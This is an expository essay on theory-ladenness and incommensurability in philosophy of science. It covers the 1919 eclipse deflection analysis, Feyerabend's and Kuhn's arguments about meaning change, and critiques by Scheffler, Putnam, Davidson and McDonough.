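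Other psychologists disagree. Gary Lupyan argues that the brain constantly uses what it has learned to predict what the eyes will see. A German group led by Karl Gegenfurtner reported in 2006 that when people adjusted a picture of a banana until it looked grey, they made it slightly blue, as though a grey banana still looked yellow to them. This resembles the purple spades. But the effect persisted even though the participants knew they were looking at an adjustable picture, so it seems to come from a lifetime of seeing yellow bananas rather than from anything they believed at the time. None of these experiments compared scientists trained in rival theories.

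### What scientists record and trust

A theory can affect how scientists describe an observation even if it does not affect what they see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of an investigator who looks at a feverish patient and might report red spots, symptoms of measles, or a case of measles. Each report assumes more theory than the one before it. If a colleague disputes the diagnosis, the two can usually still agree that the patient has red spots, provided they mean the same thing by those words. Whether they do is a separate question about language.

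Theories have a more obvious effect on what scientists choose to measure. In Kuhn's pendulum example, an Aristotelian would have measured the stone's weight, the height it was raised to and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo measured the length of the string, the angle and the time of each swing. No record of the Aristotelian experiment survives, so the contrast is a thought experiment. An Aristotelian could still have timed a swing if asked.

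Scientists may also ignore what they have recorded. In 1875 the English physicist Arthur Worthington began drawing the splashes of falling drops from what he saw in brief flashes of light, and he drew them as symmetrical. When he managed to photograph splashes in 1894, they turned out to be irregular. He then found some irregular splashes among his old drawings, which he had dismissed as accidents.

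In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's laboratory in Vienna reported that silicon and certain other elements gave off charged particles under bombardment. Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge could not confirm it. Both laboratories had people count faint flashes on a screen. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Vienna and, without telling the assistants, sometimes set the apparatus so that no particles could reach the screen. They went on reporting flashes at almost the same rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone involved then agreed to reject the Vienna counts. The assistants' expectations had probably affected their reports, but Chadwick could expose the error without first settling the dispute about the elements, because both laboratories already accepted that a particle cannot cause a flash without reaching the screen.

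### Theories behind the instruments

Feyerabend pointed out in 1969 that scientists could test a theory as well against a machine's output as against human perception. If so, the psychology of perception matters less than it first seems to. But a machine's output also needs interpreting. A doctor reading a thermometer, for example, relies on a theory about how mercury expands with heat.

Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, gives the usual reply that the theory supporting an observation need not be the theory under test. A doctor who uses a thermometer to test whether a drug reduces fever makes assumptions about mercury but not about the drug. As long as both sides of a dispute accept the theory of the instrument, they can treat its readings as common evidence.

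Scientists sometimes have to assume the theory they are testing, but this can be harmless. When Robert Millikan measured the electric charge on drops of oil, he assumed that charge comes in equal units. As the philosopher James Woodward has argued, Millikan's measurements could still have shown that this assumption was false.

The danger is greater with gravitational waves, because physicists use models based on general relativity to pick the signal out of the noise and then want to use that signal to test the theory. One check is to subtract the modelled signal and see whether what remains looks like ordinary noise. Another is to see whether the low- and high-frequency parts of the signal give the same answers. Either check could produce evidence against the theory.

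Even if these replies are right, scientists can still throw away results they dislike. In April 1912 Millikan wrote "Publish" beside the data for one of his oil drops. He then calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other values and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he left it out. Critics have accused the astronomers who tested general relativity in 1919 of something similar.

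### The eclipse of 1919

Kuhn considered Newton's and Einstein's theories incommensurable, yet astronomers could use them to predict different values for the same measurable angle. The official report on the test, Dyson, Eddington and Davidson's *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (1920), lists three possibilities for starlight that grazes the edge of the sun. Gravity might not bend the light at all. If gravity acts on light as it does on ordinary matter, Newton's law gives a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein's theory gives 1.75 arcseconds.

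The smaller deflection is 2GM/c²R and the larger is 4GM/c²R, where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. Einstein himself had calculated the smaller value in 1911. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* explains that he later realised the sun also curves the space around it, which doubles the deflection.

Astronomers could photograph stars that appear close to the sun only during a total eclipse. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised two expeditions for the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil, and Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took one to Principe, an island off West Africa. The astronomers then compared their photographs with photographs of the same stars taken at night.

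If the sun bends starlight, each star appears to move outward, and the stars nearest the sun move most. But a slight change in the telescope's magnification also moves stars outward, and it moves the farthest ones most. Astronomers have to separate the two effects, which is difficult with few stars or blurred images.

| Telescope | Plates used | Deflection found in 1919 (arcseconds) | Re-measured in 1978 |
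|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe, astrographic | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | 0.93 or 1.52 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

An astrographic telescope photographs wide areas of the sky. The margins in the table are standard deviations. The 1920 report used "probable errors" of 0.12 and 0.30, ranges with an even chance of containing the true value. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, multiplied these by about 1.5 to convert them to standard deviations. The 4-inch result is then 1.3 standard deviations above Einstein's prediction and 6.2 above the Newtonian one. The Principe result is much weaker, at 0.3 standard deviations below Einstein's prediction and 1.6 above the Newtonian one.

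The astronomers set aside the plates from the Sobral astrographic telescope, whose images had gone out of focus during the eclipse, probably because the sun had heated the mirror. If the heat had also changed the magnification by the amount the plates suggested, the deflection was 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. If it had only blurred the images, the deflection was 1.52. They had no independent way to tell which had happened.

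In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that these plates were about as good as those from Principe, and that Eddington's bias towards Einstein showed in his treatment of the evidence. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, cited letters and worksheets in reply and argued that the decision was almost certainly Dyson's. Eddington was not at Greenwich during the analysis and learned of the 4-inch result by letter. Dyson had doubted Einstein's theory, and in 1920 he told a colleague that the result was contrary to what he had expected. Dyson had at first wanted to average the two Sobral results, which gave 1.83. Eddington objected that it was arbitrary to get closer to the prediction by combining a result that disagreed with the theory with one that agreed.

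Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found a statistical mistake in the 1980 argument. Earman and Glymour had taken the scatter among the individual plates, 0.48 arcseconds, as the uncertainty of their average, which left out any error common to all the plates. Correcting this makes little difference to the conclusion. Even with the 0.48 figure, the weighted average of the results from all three telescopes is 1.82 ± 0.16, still far from 0.87. The calculation treats the errors as independent and random, so it is only a rough guide.

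Staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory re-measured the surviving Sobral plates in 1978. They recorded the stars' positions in two directions, where Dyson's team had used only one for the blurred plates, and this made it easier to separate magnification from deflection. Their value for the blurred plates, 1.55 ± 0.34, is close to the 1.52 Dyson's team got by assuming that the heat only blurred the images. The wide margin makes it weak evidence on its own, but the two Sobral telescopes together gave 1.87 ± 0.13.

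Defenders of Newton and Einstein could accept most of the evidence from the 1919 eclipse without first agreeing about gravity. They used the same optics and the same corrections for the earth's atmosphere. Both theories predicted that the deflection of starlight would shrink with distance from the sun in the same proportion, so the astronomers could calculate its size without assuming either theory. Dyson and colleagues also considered whether gas around the sun might have bent the light. They calculated that the gas one solar radius above the surface would have to be about as dense as air at 1/140 of atmospheric pressure, which they thought was out of the question.

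The astronomers needed judgement to decide whether the heated mirror had changed the magnification and how much weight to give two cloudy plates from Principe. Kennefick accepts that Eddington's enthusiasm may have made him keener than another astronomer to get a result from those plates. But most of the evidence against the Newtonian value comes from the 4-inch telescope, so the case does not depend on the Principe plates.

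Astronomers could accept the deflection without accepting the whole of general relativity. Einstein had also predicted a slight reddening of sunlight, which the American astronomer Charles St. John had looked for and not found. The 1920 report noted that Einstein's theory would need considerable changes if St. John was right. Dyson wanted astronomers to repeat the deflection test at the 1922 eclipse. An American team did so in Australia, and its result again agreed with Einstein's prediction.

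## Whether rival theories mean the same thing by their words

The astronomers who measured the 1919 eclipse plates compared one angle with two predictions. They assumed that a follower of Newton and a follower of Einstein could state those predictions in the same language. Feyerabend doubted this, because he thought that words such as "mass", "length" and "time" mean different things in the two theories. His doubt leads to an argument against neutral evidence that does not depend on how anything looks:

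1. The theory that uses a term fixes the term's meaning.
2. Rival theories have different basic principles.
3. So a term that appears in both theories has a different meaning in each.
4. One sentence can contradict another, or follow from it, only if the terms they share have the same meaning.
5. So no prediction of one theory can contradict a prediction of the other or follow from it.

The conclusion is about logic alone. Feyerabend accepted it and still believed that experiments can show which of two such theories is better.

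### Feyerabend's version

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend called a concept incommensurable with a theory if nobody can define it in the theory's basic terms or connect it to them by a correct empirical statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories related in this way "deductively disjoint". In 1977 Feyerabend wrote that by incommensurability he had meant "deductive disjointedness, and nothing else".

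Feyerabend limited the claim to universal theories, such as Newton's theory of gravitation. People can test "all ravens are black" by looking at ravens, but to test Newton's theory they first deduce narrower regularities from it, such as the shape of an orbit, and then check those.

Feyerabend also assumed that scientists read their theories realistically, as descriptions of what exists. An instrumentalist, who treats a theory only as a device for making predictions, can use Newton's theory for bridges and Einstein's for satellites without contradicting himself. Feyerabend regarded this as an evasion. He complained that instrumentalists treat the new theory as a mere tool but still take the old, familiar principles as true descriptions, and never explain why they treat the two differently.

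Feyerabend criticized three accounts of how a new theory relates to an older one. Carl Hempel held that scientists explain a law by deducing it from a more general theory. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher, held that one science reduces to another when its laws follow from the other's, and that the reduced science's terms keep their meanings. Popper wanted a new theory to reproduce the old one's successes but also contradict it somewhere, so that an experiment could refute the old theory.

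Part of Feyerabend's case against Hempel and Nagel rests on inconsistency between theories, not on changes in meaning. Galileo held that bodies near the earth fall with constant acceleration. On Newton's theory, the acceleration increases slightly as a body gets closer to the earth's centre. Over a fall of 100 metres it changes by about 3 parts in 100,000, which Galileo could not have detected but which makes the two laws inconsistent. A Newtonian therefore cannot deduce Galileo's law, but can deduce a slightly different one and explain why Galileo's was nearly right, as Popper had already pointed out. Because the two laws contradict each other, they are not incommensurable in Feyerabend's sense.

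Feyerabend used the medieval theory of impetus as an example of incommensurability. On this theory, a thrower gives a stone an inner force, its impetus, which keeps pushing the stone until air and weight use it up. In empty space, nothing uses up the impetus, so it stays constant and the stone moves at constant speed. Newton's first law gives the same motion. Even the usual measure of impetus, mass times velocity, is the same as that of Newton's momentum.

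Feyerabend argued that a Newtonian cannot define impetus as momentum, because impetus causes motion and momentum results from it. The Newtonian also cannot define impetus as the force that keeps a body moving, because by Newton's second law the force on a body moving at constant velocity is zero. He cannot even hypothesize that impetus is present wherever momentum is, since he would then have to accept a push that his own theory rules out.

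This argument uses the word "force" as though it meant the same in both theories. Feyerabend noticed this problem and answered that critics who deny that "force" has a common meaning have already conceded his conclusion. That is a good reply to Nagel, but it makes the disagreement between the two theories harder to describe. Sankey reports that Dudley Shapere, an American philosopher, asked whether incommensurable theories are rivals at all. If a Newtonian and a believer in impetus share no meanings, they may be talking about different things.

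Feyerabend later explained that such theories are rivals because the things one describes cannot exist if the other is true. But stating this contradiction requires some words that apply to both theories. The claim that only certain central terms differ in meaning is easier to defend, and it leaves the followers of both theories with a good deal of common vocabulary.

Nagel himself had seen that words can change their meaning. In classical thermodynamics, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at the higher temperature to the heat it gives off at the lower one. Feyerabend argued that this concept of temperature includes a second law of thermodynamics that allows no exceptions. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, allows small exceptions, and Feyerabend saw one in Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a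 liquid.

Nagel wrote that if physicists redefine "temperature" as average molecular energy, they can deduce a sentence that looks like the old gas law but means something else. He concluded that a proper reduction needs a further hypothesis connecting the two kinds of temperature. Feyerabend agreed that the meaning changes but rejected the hypothesis as false. He welcomed the change as a sign of progress.

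Some philosophers objected that a layman who says his milk is at 10 degrees cannot be talking about molecules, since he may never have heard of them. Feyerabend did not dispute this, and he allowed that a person may use both the everyday and the molecular concept of temperature on different occasions. But he claimed that nobody who accepts the molecular theory can consistently use both in the same argument.

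### How much change in theory changes meaning

Feyerabend's argument that theories fix the meanings of words started from instruments, whose readings scientists have to interpret. Galileo's thermoscope, an early instrument for showing heat, seemed at first to measure a simple property of hot bodies. Physicists later realised that its readings also depended on air pressure, and reinterpreted them. Feyerabend thought that we also need theories to interpret what people report, even when they use everyday words. For example, some people argued that the earth cannot be round because those on the far side would fall off. They used "down" for a single direction throughout space, whereas Newtonians use it for the direction towards the earth's centre.

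If a whole theory fixes the meaning of its terms, any change in the theory changes the meaning of every term. A physicist who corrected the fifth decimal place of the gravitational constant would give "mass" a new meaning, and could no longer contradict what he had said about mass the day before. This is implausible, so defenders of the argument need to say which changes in a theory alter the meanings of its terms.

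In a 1965 reply to the American philosopher Peter Achinstein, Feyerabend offered a criterion for when a new theory changes the meanings of terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meanings change when the new theory leaves the old concepts with nothing to apply to, or when it changes the whole system for classifying things. A small correction to the strength of gravity would not change meanings by this criterion, but Feyerabend thought that replacing Newton's theory with general relativity did.

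Shapere objected in 1966 that scientists can sort the same things into classes in many ways, depending on their purposes. Mesons, for example, are short-lived particles that physicists discovered after the electron and the proton. Physicists could class them as a new kind of thing or as another variety of elementary particle. By Feyerabend's criterion, meaning would change under one classification but not the other.

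Shapere's objection undermines the general step from a difference in principles to a difference in the meaning of every shared word. It still allows that some meanings change. "Impetus" and "planet" are clear cases, and any reasonable criterion should include them. One has to examine particular terms to see how far their use depends on the principles in dispute. A Newtonian and his opponent mean different things by "down", but both expect a stone that drops from a table in Athens to land on the floor.

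### Different meanings, same objects

Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher, attacked a different part of the argument in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967). He relied on a distinction between the sense of an expression, roughly the way it presents something, and its reference, the thing it picks out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus. If one astronomer claims that the morning star has a moon and another claims that the evening star has none, they cannot both be right. Two claims can therefore conflict even if the people making them associate different ideas with their words, as long as the words refer to the same thing.

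This reply is correct about logic, but it helps only where reference stays the same. Sankey points out that scientific terms can change in reference as well as sense. "Planet" once applied to the sun and now applies to the earth. In that case astronomers can still use names for individual bodies, since a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Copernican both used "Mars" for the same light in the sky.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that what a term refers to is much more stable than Kuhn and Feyerabend supposed. On his causal account, someone introduces a term while in contact with a sample of the thing, and later speakers use it to refer to whatever earlier speakers referred to. Archimedes did not know that gold is an element with 79 protons, but on this view he and a modern chemist refer to the same metal, and he could have been wrong about whether a particular piece was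 gold. When nobody can point to the thing itself, a speaker can introduce the term through an effect, for example by using "electricity" for whatever produces certain sparks.

The account has trouble with terms that refer to nothing. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that they thought burning bodies release. If "phlogiston" had meant simply whatever causes things to burn, it might have referred to oxygen, and its defenders would have been talking about oxygen all along. To avoid this result, one has to add part of their description, such as that the substance leaves a burning body. But then the theory once again helps to determine what the word refers to. (Philip Kitcher later suggested that the reference of "phlogiston" varied from one use to another.)

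Pointing at a sample does not by itself settle what a word refers to. A gold ring is a sample of gold, but also of metal and of jewellery, so the speaker has to indicate which kind he means. A word's reference can also change by accident. The philosopher Gareth Evans noted that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, until European travellers mistakenly applied it to the island. Many philosophers now explain reference by combining causal contact with a little description. Sankey thinks that even on these mixed accounts, the terms of two theories will rarely refer to entirely different things.

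That seems right for most terms, since scientists can agree on a brief description of gold or electricity without agreeing on a theory of it. It does not help with "impetus". If Newton's theory is correct, the word refers to nothing, so a Newtonian has no corresponding term to use in a conflicting claim. But he and a believer in impetus can both refer to the stone and the place where it lands.

### Davidson and untranslatable languages

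Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that the idea of a completely untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. He began by joking that Kuhn was very good at describing, in modern English, how things were before a scientific revolution.

Davidson's main argument is about truth. An alien conceptual scheme would have to be a language with many true sentences that nobody could translate into ours. But Davidson thought that we understand truth in a foreign language only through translation. We know, for example, that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Without any translation, we could not understand what it would mean for the alien sentences to be true, or even tell whether the aliens were speaking or just making noises.

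Davidson also argued against the idea that translation can partly fail. To interpret a stranger's words, we have to assume that she agrees with us about most things. If one of her sentences then puzzles us, we can suppose either that she has a strange belief or that she means something unusual by a word. He thought no evidence could force us to choose one explanation over the other.

This last claim is too strong for some of Kuhn's examples. When a Ptolemaic astronomer called the sun a planet, he might have held a false belief about the sun or used "planet" differently than we do. But the Greek word meant "wanderer", and astronomers applied it to bodies that move against the background of the fixed stars. The sun appears to do this, so he was not mistaken in his use of the word. This is good evidence that the word's meaning has changed.

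Kuhn replied that understanding a language is different from translating it. As a graduate student he had found Aristotle's physics full of absurd remarks about motion. They began to make sense when he realised that the Greek word *kinesis*, which translators render as "motion", also covers growth, decay and changes of quality. A historian learns to use such words together and then teaches them to his readers. Kuhn thought that such a historian had become bilingual without translating anything. Feyerabend made a similar point in 1962, observing that children learn a first language without another to translate from.

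A follower of Davidson could answer that Kuhn's explanation of *kinesis* is a long translation. The dispute is then partly about what counts as a translation. On either view, a scientist can learn what a rival's words mean, so the lack of matching terms does not prevent him from testing the rival's predictions. Davidson's argument about truth applies only to a whole language. Sankey notes that Kuhn and Feyerabend usually had in mind a limited technical vocabulary within a natural language that the rival scientists shared.

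### A collision that does not depend on "mass"

Kuhn and Feyerabend both used "mass" as an example of a word whose meaning differs between theories. Kuhn argued that Newton's mass is conserved while Einstein's is convertible with energy, so the laws derived from Einstein's theory for slow-moving bodies are about something other than Newton's mass. Feyerabend argued that mass is a property of the body itself in Newton's theory, but in relativity it is a relation between the body and a frame of reference, the coordinate system used to describe its motion.

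In the 1980s Allan Franklin, an American physicist and philosopher, proposed an experiment for comparing the two theories without first settling what "mass" means. A particle strikes an identical particle at rest, and their total kinetic energy stays the same. In some cases, both particles leave at the same angle on either side of the original path, and A is the angle between their paths in these cases.

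In Newton's theory, a particle of mass m and speed v has energy ½mv² and momentum mv. By symmetry, both particles leave with the same speed, u. Conservation of energy gives ½mv² = 2 × ½mu², so u = v/√2. Conservation of momentum along the original path gives mv = 2mu cos(A/2), so cos(A/2) = 1/√2. The angle A between the particles' paths is therefore 90 degrees, however fast the first particle was moving.

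In relativity, the result depends on the Lorentz factor of the incoming particle, g = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. This equals 1 for a particle at rest and grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light. The incoming particle has energy gmc² and momentum mc√(g² − 1), and the particle at rest has energy mc². Each outgoing particle takes half the total energy, so each has a Lorentz factor of (g + 1)/2. Conservation of momentum then gives

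√(g² − 1) = 2 √(((g + 1)/2)² − 1) cos(A/2),

which simplifies to cos²(A/2) = (g + 1)/(g + 3), or

tan(A/2) = √(2/(g + 1)).

| Speed of incoming particle (fraction of c) | g | Newton's angle | Relativity's angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.005 | 90° | 89.9° |
| 0.50 | 1.155 | 90° | 87.9° |
| 0.80 | 1.667 | 90° | 81.8° |
| 0.943 | 3 | 90° | 70.5° |
| 0.995 | 10 | 90° | 46.2° |

The mass m cancels out of both calculations, so followers of the two theories can measure the angle on a photograph of the tracks and see whether it is nearer 90 degrees or 70.5 without agreeing about mass. In 1932 the British physicist F. C. Champion photographed fast electrons striking other electrons in a cloud chamber, where particles leave visible trails. The angles fitted relativity and were smaller than Newton's theory allows.

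Such a measurement shows that Newton's mechanics gives the wrong angle at high speed, provided the usual auxiliary assumptions hold. For instance, the particles must be identical, and no third particle may carry off energy unnoticed. Both sides can check the first assumption with slow collisions, because both theories predict an angle very close to 90 degrees at low speed if the particles have equal mass.

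A defender of incommensurability can answer that the two physicists mean different things even by "70.5 degrees", since their theories differ about space and time. Feyerabend had addressed this kind of case in 1962 by separating the meaning of an observer's report from its cause. He imagined a robot with no sense organs but with a theory built into it. The theory predicts well if the robot responds to a situation in the same way as people who have learned to get around by observation, and nobody has to compare what the responses mean. On this account, Champion's photographs could count in favour of relativity without any prediction of relativity contradicting one of Newton's.

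The answer is consistent, but it makes the claim about meaning much less important. If both physicists apply "70.5 degrees" to the same photographs and agree that this result rules out 90, any remaining difference in meaning does not affect the test.

The defender has a better case about mass itself. Physicists today mostly use "mass" to mean rest mass, which does not change with speed. *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability* (2018) traces the idea that mass grows with speed to an unnecessary reading of certain formulae, and argues that the concept of mass cannot settle whether the theories are incommensurable. But rest mass is not quite Newton's mass. Two particles of mass m have a combined mass of 2m in Newton's theory, while in relativity the pair in Franklin's collision with g = 3 has a combined rest mass of √8 m, or about 2.83m.

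The American philosopher Hartry Field suggested in 1973 that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to rest mass and partly to relativistic mass, which grows with speed. Some of Newton's statements are true of both, so we can call them true without deciding which he meant. Field keeps much of Scheffler's reply but concedes that no single term in relativity translates Newton's "mass".

Franklin's example shows that Newton's and Einstein's theories have some comparable consequences, but not that Newton's theory, with its original meanings, can be deduced from Einstein's. Yang (2021), in *Do Kuhn's Cases of the Theory-Change from Newtonian to Einsteinian Physics Support …*, goes further and denies that either the change in "mass" or the supposed lack of neutral observations supports Kuhn. A defender of incommensurability could still look for another pair of theories with no measurable quantity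 in common. Prelević, in *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, argues that Kuhn's own examples do not provide such a pair, since a mismatch between some of the terms in two paradigms does not make the paradigms incommensurable as wholes.

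## Kuhn's later account of incompatible classifications

Kuhn came to agree that a mismatch between two theories usually affects only some of their terms. In 1962 he had used "incommensurable" for differences in methods, observations and concepts. By 1982 he applied it only to language, and called two theories incommensurable if there is no language into which both can be translated without loss. From the late 1980s he narrowed it again, to the words scientists use to sort things into kinds. Philosophers call this last version taxonomic incommensurability.

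Kuhn sketched the view in his 1990 address *The Road Since Structure* and planned to defend it in a book called *The Plurality of Worlds*. When he died in 1996, he had drafted five of its nine chapters and part of a sixth. The philosopher Bojana Mladenović edited these drafts for *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022). Kuhn left only sparse notes for the last three chapters, on truth, rationality and progress, so readers have to piece together his final views on those subjects from lectures and essays.

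### The no-overlap principle

A kind term is a word such as "dog", "gold" or "planet" that sorts things into classes. People who learn a kind term also learn what to expect of its members, such as how swans behave. Kuhn's no-overlap principle says that two kind terms may share members only if one kind contains the other. "Dog" and "mammal" may share members because every dog is a mammal, but no dog is also a cat. If people found an animal that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redraw part of their classification, not just add a word. European naturalists had this trouble with the platypus, which has fur and produces milk but also has a duck-like beak and lays eggs.

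The word "planet" shows how two theories can break the principle. Ptolemaic astronomers counted seven planets: the moon, Mercury, Venus, the sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicans counted six: Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The two kinds share five members, but neither contains the other, because only the first includes the sun and moon and only the second includes the earth.

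Suppose a Ptolemaic astronomer adds a new word, "c-planet", for what Copernicus calls a planet. He expects Mars to circle the earth because it is a planet, but he should also expect it to circle the sun because it is a c-planet. He cannot remove the conflict by making one kind a subclass of the other, since only the planets include the sun and only the c-planets include the earth. To use Copernicus's term as Copernicus did, he has to give up his own term and find new classes for the sun and the moon.

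He could avoid the new term by naming the six bodies and asking whether each travels round the sun. Brahe did something like this when he proposed that Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. The two sides could therefore state their disagreement one body at a time. But a list of six names is not a kind, and it can't be used to classify bodies that were still undiscovered, such as Uranus.

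Kuhn borrowed a similar example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, such as *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, but none with the same range as the English "mat". A French speaker can correctly describe each situation in which a cat sits on a mat, but no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations as "the cat sat on the mat".

Kuhn called incommensurability local because it affects only a cluster of related terms. Between Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomy, "planet", "star" and "satellite" change meaning together, while "Mars", "midnight" and "degree" do not. Astronomers can therefore still compare the two theories' predictions of where Mars will be at midnight on a given date.

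Kuhn also thought that the vocabularies of two communities must largely agree for anyone to learn the other side's terms or evaluate a theory that required new ones. According to Mladenović's *Editor's Introduction* to the 2022 volume, he came to believe that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution can always understand each other, because they have had much the same training. Differences in vocabulary build up over time, so a revolution looks sudden and complete only to a historian who compares scientists centuries apart. This is a large concession, because in 1962 Kuhn had described the rivals themselves as talking past one another.

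### Kinds that overlap within one science

If the no-overlap principle is true of scientific kinds, it should hold within a single science. McDonough (2003) argued in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name* that it often does not. Chemists divide the elements into metals, semimetals and nonmetals, but they also group them into families, the columns of the periodic table. The nitrogen family includes both nitrogen, a nonmetal, and bismuth, a metal, so it overlaps with the metals although neither group contains the other. In biology, "female", "mammal" and "carnivore" overlap in the same way. So do "ring" and "gold" in one of Kuhn's own examples. He pointed out that no gold ring is a silver ring, but every gold ring is both a ring and a piece of gold.

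Hacking, who defended a version of Kuhn's principle in 1993, raised a counterexample himself. Arsenic is a mineral and hemlock is a vegetable, but both are poisons. He tried to exclude "poison" by requiring scientific kinds to be what John Stuart Mill called real kinds, about which there is almost no end of things to discover. McDonough replied that metals and halogens (the family that includes chlorine) are real kinds if anything is.

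Hacking also hinted that the principle might follow from the logic of kind words. But a sentence that puts an animal in two overlapping kinds can make sense. McDonough observed that "Cows are meat eaters" is false but not a misuse of language. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, who criticised the principle in 1998 by pointing to categories that cut across one another, had made a similar point.

A defender of Kuhn could restrict the principle to terms that people learn by contrast with one another, such as "solid", "liquid" and "gas". "Metal" contrasts with "nonmetal" but not with the names of the families, so the periodic table would no longer be a counterexample. But this restriction does not help with "mass" and "force", which do not belong to such a set. Mladenović reports that Kuhn thought incommensurability in mature science arises mainly in terms like these, and that in his notes he seems to doubt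 whether the principle applies to all of them.

McDonough proposed dropping the no-overlap principle within a science and keeping it between rival ones. Two classifications are then incompatible if the kinds of one cut across the kinds of the other. This correctly makes the Ptolemaic and Copernican classifications of planets incompatible, and it allows the overlapping kinds of the periodic table. It does not explain why a chemist can call bismuth both a metal and a member of the nitrogen family, but a Ptolemaic astronomer can't call Mars both a planet and a c-planet.

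The most likely answer is that the astronomer's two terms involve conflicting laws of motion, while the laws associated with the chemist's terms are all true of bismuth. Kuhn came close to this answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists cannot import a rival's kind term when it would place the same objects under different natural laws. But if conflicting laws cause the problem, overlap is only a result of it, and astronomers can investigate by observation which law describes Mars's motion.

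### Learning the other language

Kuhn once described a historian's reading of old science as a special sort of translation, but he later withdrew that description. To translate an old term, the historian needs a term in her own language that picks out the same things, and if her language lacks one, the no-overlap principle prevents her from adding it. She has to become bilingual, as Kuhn did with Aristotle's physics, and keep the two languages apart. Otherwise, she may treat evidence about a sentence in one language as evidence about a sentence with the same words in the other.

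Aristotle's claim that there is no void is an example. He defined a body's place as the inner surface of whatever surrounds it, so a place with no body in it is a contradiction. As Mladenović notes, the claim is therefore a tautology in his vocabulary. A modern reader takes it as a prediction that a good enough vacuum pump could refute. Under Aristotle's definition, emptying a jar would not refute the claim, though it might persuade people that the definition was not useful.

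Kuhn therefore divided the evaluation of a statement into two steps. First, we ask whether the statement can be true or false at all, which he thought depends on the vocabulary. Then we ask whether the evidence supports it, using something like the ordinary rules of evidence.

McDonough doubted that translation is the main difficulty, and compared scientists who change frameworks to people who change card games. In Panguingue, a form of rummy, players can score with three cards of one suit in sequence, which Canasta does not allow. An experienced Panguingue player may hold on to sequences in Canasta, a mistake a beginner would not make, but he will also learn much of the new game faster than a beginner would. Differences in dealing or scoring could confuse him just as easily. McDonough concluded that scientists may have trouble with any part of a rival's disciplinary matrix, not just its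 classification, which brings the account closer to Kuhn's original one.

### Specialties as species

Kuhn compared science to biological evolution at the end of his 1962 book. For many years he thought of a revolution as equivalent to a mutation. By 1990 he thought it was more like the formation of a new species, because after a revolution there are usually more specialties than before. Some new specialties split off from a parent field, as many sciences did from philosophy and medicine. Others grow up between two existing fields, as molecular biology did. People at first welcomed it as a reunification of the sciences, but it became one more specialty with its own journals and departments.

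On this view, differences in vocabulary keep specialties apart, just as barriers to interbreeding keep species apart. Each group of scientists can then develop concepts suited to its own problems. Kuhn reached this conclusion "with much reluctance", because it meant a unified science might be impossible and trying hard to create one might slow the growth of knowledge.

The chemist and the physicist who disagreed about whether a helium atom is a molecule fit this picture well. Each uses the word in a way that suits his own field, so neither has to give up his usage, and they have no choice between theories for neutral evidence to settle. The Copernican revolution fits less well, because Ptolemaic astronomy died out rather than surviving as a neighbouring specialty. Kuhn also gave only a few examples of branching and presented it as a consequence of first principles. To show that vocabulary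 keeps specialties apart, he would have had to rule out simpler causes, such as nobody having time to master two fields.

### Whether science approaches the truth

Kuhn compared the development of science to evolution. Species adapt to their surroundings without moving towards a goal, and he thought that scientists likewise solve the problems in front of them without their theories getting steadily closer to the truth about the world.

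Kuhn argued that scientists never judge a theory from a neutral position outside history. They ask whether their existing beliefs or a proposed change works better, while holding fixed the beliefs that both sides share. They can do this rationally whether the shared beliefs are true or false. Kuhn inferred that the result cannot show which side is closer to the truth. This does not follow, because scientists might rank two theories correctly with the help of a false assumption, just as a kitchen scale that reads 100 grams too high still shows which of two parcels is heavier.

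Kuhn thought there was no common scale for measuring how close Aristotle's and Newton's statements are to the truth, because neither vocabulary can express all the statements of the other. He also saw no consistent direction in successive theories' accounts of what exists. In the 1969 postscript, he wrote that in some important respects Einstein's general relativity is closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's.

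Feyerabend also denied that science approaches the truth. In *Against Method* (1975) he described knowledge as a growing ocean of incompatible alternatives. He held that a theory replacing an incommensurable one implies that the old concepts apply to nothing. If so, the new concepts can hardly be more accurate versions of the old ones.

Kuhn did not think scientists invent the world. He called it "entirely solid" and said it could provide decisive evidence against a hypothesis. He also refused to define truth as whatever the evidence justifies, because two people can have good evidence for incompatible beliefs and at most one of them can be right. He hoped to find another theory of truth but never did. Mladenović thinks he did not need one, since he really wanted to explain how scientific communities decide which statements to accept.

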